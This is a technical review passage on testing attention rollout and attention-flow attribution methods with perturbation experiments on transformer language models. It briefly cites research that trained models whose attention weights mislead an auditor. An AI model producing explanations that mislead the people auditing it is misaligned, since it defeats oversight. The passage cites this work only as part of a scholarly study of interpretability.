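A masking experiment on grade-school mathematics problems gives some evidence that high-flow tokens matter. The researchers blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let Qwen3-4B generate the rest again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked low-flow tokens. But blocking a sink also changes a model's behaviour, because softmax moves the sink's attention weight to other tokens. The experiment therefore shows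 that high-flow tokens affect the answer, but not that they carry information to it.

For training, FlowTracer modifies GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit. FlowTracer multiplies the training signal by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, for responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. The middle column gives results for selecting tokens by attention scores without tracing paths.

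| Model and response length | GRPO | Attention scores | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K | 37.1 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K | 44.8 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K | 39.4 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 50.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

Tracing paths adds 0.8 to 2.1 points over using attention scores alone. On Qwen3-8B with short responses, giving extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the least flow lowered accuracy to 37.8, so the ranking of tokens by flow matters.

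The training experiments tested whether flow is useful, and their results give little support for reading the scores as amounts of information. When the researchers weighted each token in Qwen3-4B by its actual flow value, average accuracy was 28.7, compared with 37.1 for ordinary GRPO. A few tokens have very large flow values and dominate the training signal. The researchers conclude that flow is more reliable as a ranking than as a continuous weight.

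## Perturbation tests of attention-flow scores

To test an attention-flow ranking, researchers compare it with a measure of importance that doesn't come from multiplying or routing attention weights. Usually they delete, mask or replace tokens and measure how much the output changes. Comparing the ranking with gradients takes less compute. Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and alter the attention weights. They were already doing this in 2019, a year before rollout and flow appeared, in a dispute over whether attention explains anything.

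### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, moving it to very different words should change the prediction. They tested this mostly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They shuffled each text's attention weights at random and measured the change in output. For each text, they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

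Very different weights can give almost the same output if the vectors they multiply are similar. In a recurrent network, each word's vector contains information about its neighbours, so similar vectors are probably common.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and had found a separate set of weights for each text, so perhaps no single model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added that nobody would rely on weights a model never produces. They trained models whose actual attention weights could mislead an auditor.

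*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such a second model did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that even a large difference is hard to interpret, because the second model's attention may be another legitimate explanation. For example, a film review can contain several words that each justify the label "positive".

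The dispute was largely about whether a model's output determines its attention weights. For rollout and flow, it matters more whether the tokens they score highly affect the output.

### The 2020 tests of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. It has six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It classifies from the final vector of an added class token, and its accuracy was 96%. In the deletion test, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. For each sentence, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention scores, then averaged the correlations over 2,000 test sentences. They repeated the comparison with gradients in place of the probability changes.

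| Comparison | Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Deletion | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Deletion | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. With 2,000 sentences, the standard errors of the deletion averages are below 0.01, so chance can't explain a gap of 0.4. The gap is good evidence against treating a late layer's attention weights as weights on the input words.

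The perturbation results are weaker evidence for tracing paths, because the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well. On deletion, they score 0.69, compared with 0.71 for rollout through all six layers. On gradients, they score 0.53, compared with 0.54 for rollout. First-layer weights already refer to input tokens, so they don't need converting. Flow's 0.61 on gradients is the only score clearly higher than the first layer's.

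In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves the class token's weight on every other token and raises its weight on itself. The order of the other tokens doesn't change, so the drop from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout must come from the class token's own rank. A drop of this size is plausible, since moving the lowest-ranked token in a 15-token sentence to the top reduces a perfect rank correlation to 0.63. Later layers usually shrink the class token's share of its own vector, which probably accounts for part of rollout's improvement with depth.

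Abnar and Zuidema also looked at single sentences. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, changing "article" to "articles" flipped the model's answer. Rollout and flow both gave a high score to "article", but also to "systems", a plural noun that should be irrelevant. In a sentence the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Replacing this noun with a singular one flipped the answer, so the scores pointed to the source of this error.

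The result did not carry over to a larger pretrained model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These are averages over only 100 samples, with standard errors of about 0.02, so they give little reason to prefer any of the three. Abnar and Zuidema report no deletion test for this model. The strong 2020 result comes from one small model trained for one grammatical task.

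### The Generalized Attention Flow benchmark

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a broader comparison in 2025, using a pretrained encoder for each of five text-classification datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, Yelp and Amazon contain customer reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%.

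Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report two metrics, both averaged over texts and masking levels. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the fall in the probability of the predicted label, so higher is better. LOdds is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so lower is better. If masking reduces a probability from 0.9 to 0.45, LOdds is −0.69, and if it reduces it to 0.09, LOdds is −2.30. LOdds therefore gives more weight than AOPC to texts whose predicted label becomes very improbable.

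The table shows AOPC for eight of the 14 methods, with a simple average in the last column.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| Plain flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| AttGrads | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 | 0.379 |
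| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| Flow with gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 | 0.417 |
| Flow with weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 | 0.438 |

Rollout is worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB, by both AOPC and LOdds. Plain flow is better than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB by AOPC, and on every dataset except IMDB and Yelp by LOdds. Plain flow in this benchmark is the joint flow with a log barrier and no residual connections, so these figures don't directly test the 2020 version of attention flow.

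Most of the best method's advantage over raw attention comes from using gradients. Plain flow raises the average AOPC by 0.022 over raw attention, and multiplying the weights by gradients raises it by a further 0.074. Gradients have an advantage in this test because they are gradients of the model's output. Plain flow uses only attention weights, so it gives the same scores whichever label we want to explain.

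The reverse comparison is between gradient methods with and without flow. AttGrads uses the gradients of attention weights without computing a flow, and AttCAT combines token features, their gradients and attention weights. Outside IMDB, flow with gradients beats AttGrads by only about 0.01 on average, and flow with weights × gradients beats AttCAT by about the same amount. On IMDB the gaps are 0.154 and 0.127, so the evidence that flow adds much to gradients comes almost entirely from one dataset. Neither comparison isolates the effect of flow, because the methods also differ in other ways. A controlled test would multiply the same gradient-weighted matrices instead of computing a flow from them.

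Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also masked the lowest-scoring tokens, which should barely affect the prediction. Plain flow's figures on Amazon, 0.388 and −1.923, are the same as for masking the highest-scoring tokens. The other methods' AOPC on Amazon is between 0.092 and 0.174, so someone probably copied plain flow's values from the first table into the second. On the other four datasets, plain flow beats raw attention on IMDB and Yelp but loses on SST-2 and AG News. A third table, which reports classification accuracy and related measures after masking, seems to contain another error, since raw attention and plain gradients have identical values in 19 of 20 cases.

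The captions call the best method's advantage statistically significant, but the significance test in the appendix doesn't support this for Yelp. One method counts as better only if the test value is below 0.5, and for Yelp it is between 0.81 and 0.92. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews are responsible, but they did not test this.

### Tests on current language models

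Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test on decoder-only models, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all with at most 4 billion parameters. Their 576 prompts cover four tasks. In single-hop lookup, the prompt contains records such as "river: M" and asks for the letter paired with one key. In two-hop lookup, the key leads to a word, which leads to a letter. In first-value recall, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first. The remaining prompts ask questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs.

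In each prompt, they chose 12 tokens and replaced each with another token of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter. On the lookup and recall tasks, they measured how much each replacement changed the gap between the right answer's score and the score of a letter that never appears as a value. On the Wikipedia questions, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They tested each token with two random replacements and averaged the sizes of the two changes to measure the token's importance. They fixed the code and the decision rule before taking any of these measurements.

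The table gives average rank correlations. "Repeat" is the correlation between the two replacements, which shows how noisy a single replacement is. "Nearness" ranks tokens by how close they are to the end of the prompt.

| Task | Prompts | Repeat | Nearness | Rollout | Flow | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
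| First-value recall | 131 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Attention flow is almost useless here. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of their content. Its correlation of −0.50 on two-hop lookup follows from the layout of those prompts, which put the relevant records just before the question. If those records had come first, attention flow would have appeared to work well. A test of a position-biased method therefore needs important tokens at many positions.

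RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, uses the same weights as rollout but scores a token by its single best path. Each edge costs one divided by its weight, the cost of a path is the sum of its edges, and the score is one divided by the lowest cost. For position 3 of the running example, the lowest costs are

- token 1: 1/0.4 + 1/1 = 3.5
- token 2: 1/0.6 + 1/0.4 ≈ 4.17
- token 3: 1/0.6 + 1/0.6 ≈ 3.33

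RIFT therefore ranks token 3 first, then token 1, then token 2. Having many weak paths to the answer does not raise an early token's score, because RIFT counts only the strongest path.

Even a much simpler score does better than rollout. This score is the largest head-averaged attention weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer. Its correlations are roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across the nine sets of prompts, compared with about 0.03 to 0.37 for rollout. Both scores start from the same weights, so rollout loses useful information when it combines the layers.

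*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different test. The test replaces token vectors with zeros and measures the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is this probability when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability when only those tokens are kept, so higher is better. The total is recovery minus disruption. The datasets are Known 1000 (completing factual statements), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and IMDB.

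| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaging the last position's attention over the layers beats rollout on all three datasets. On SQuAD, it comes close to the best method, which also uses the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the score of the target word. Rollout is worse than a random order on Known 1000. The poor result for Information Flow Routes is surprising because its edges measure contributions instead of attention weights alone. Ferrando and Voita designed the routes to select important edges, not to rank tokens, which may partly explain the poor result.

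Earlier checks gave rollout somewhat better results. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) includes it in a test that blocks attention to up to 20% of the context tokens, which keeps the other tokens at their original positions. Jin and colleagues describe the agreement in the few existing checks as moderate to weak, and cite a figure of about 0.5 from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026). HETA itself uses a rollout restricted to paths that end at the predicted token. It combines this with second derivatives and a measure of how far the output distribution shifts, so its good results don't show how much the rollout contributes.

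Jin and colleagues tested rollout and flow without any correction for position. Dividing by a uniform-attention baseline might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Controlling how much of the text remains

A perturbation test can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to how it ranks tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in a test by Zhao and Shan that treats scores as probabilities. The sufficiency version of the test keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score, sets it to zero otherwise, and compares the model's output with the original output. If a method gives every token a high score, the test keeps most of the vectors, so the output changes less.

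On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while raw attention kept 17. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for raw attention and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the tokens. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.47. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.28 and stay in the same order. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. They also run a comprehensiveness version, which removes high-scoring tokens instead of keeping them.

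They ran each version with dynamic routing and with fixed routing. In dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text. In fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original text, so only the content that moves along the edges changes. The table gives averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and higher values are better.

| Test | Routing | Raw attention | Random scores |
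|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Dynamic | 0.493 | 0.427 |
| Comprehensiveness | Dynamic | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Sufficiency | Fixed | 0.569 | 0.482 |
| Comprehensiveness | Fixed | 0.516 | 0.466 |

In the second row, raw attention does worse than random scores because of one dataset, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its values are far larger than those of the other datasets, at 1.57 for raw attention and 1.89 for random scores. A value above one means the altered text changes the output more than setting every token to zero does. Without BoolQ, raw attention does better than random scores, at 0.57 compared with 0.50.

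With dynamic routing, the attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task, or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

They did not test rollout or flow, but their two kinds of routing would be useful for doing so. Rollout and flow hold the attention weights at their recorded values, so fixed routing tests the quantity these methods are meant to estimate. Dynamic routing tests how the model would respond if a word were removed, which is what users more often want to know. If rollout did well with fixed routing but badly with dynamic routing, the changing attention weights would be the likely cause. If it did badly with both, the cause would more likely be its other assumptions.

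### Limits of perturbation tests

Masked texts are unlike those the model saw in training. Replacing half the words in a sentence with zeros may therefore change the output even if those words were unimportant. The Generalized Attention Flow benchmark masks up to 90% of a text and gives results at that level the same weight as results at 10%. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has this problem.

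The choice of substitute for a missing word also affects the result. Sarpong and Commey distinguish filling a gap from a fixed reference from filling it with what is likely given the rest of the input. The two generally agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Jin and colleagues replaced each word with another of the same kind, which avoids the strangest inputs, but two such replacements agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71 across their sets of prompts. Walker and Ewetz replaced deleted sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which may affect how the model processes the text that follows.

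Random sampling is another source of error when a model generates text. In the masking experiment in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Qwen3-4B sampled its answers to 500 mathematics problems, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without masking. The 14.9% change rate when low-flow tokens were masked gives a rough idea of how often this could have happened.

Comparing scores with gradients avoids strange inputs, but gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word. On the lookup and recall tasks, the gradient multiplied by the input correlated with the replacement effects at only 0.18 to 0.33. The choice of reference can also change which method does better. When Jin and colleagues compared the scores with gradients instead of replacement effects, rollout matched or beat RIFT for two of the instruction-tuned models. Attribution methods often disagree with each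 other. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

A good ranking also doesn't show that information took the paths used to calculate the score. In Jin and colleagues' lookup and recall tasks, a score that only marks the relevant records' tokens, with no information about layers or paths, reaches a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. TokenRank's masking test has the same limitation, since patches can be important for many reasons besides indirect attention.

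To test a path, we have to block it. In the running example, rollout gives token 2 a 24% share of position 3's final vector, all through the layer 1 edge from position 3 to token 2. Deleting token 2 would show that it matters, but not which path its information took to position 3. If rollout is right, blocking that edge should remove token 2's whole effect on position 3, and blocking attention from position 3 to position 2 in layer 2 should change nothing. Yu and Xia's experiment on musical chords came closer to this test by cutting selected edges, but it cut them all together, so the result supports the set of edges and not any single path.

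Researchers could also test a prediction from RIFT this way. In 94 to 100% of prompts, RIFT's best path for the token that contains the answer moves between positions only once. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, that move usually happens at layer 20 of 28 on the lookup and recall tasks. Jin and colleagues present this layer as a candidate for where the model reads the answer, but they have not yet checked it by blocking the move.
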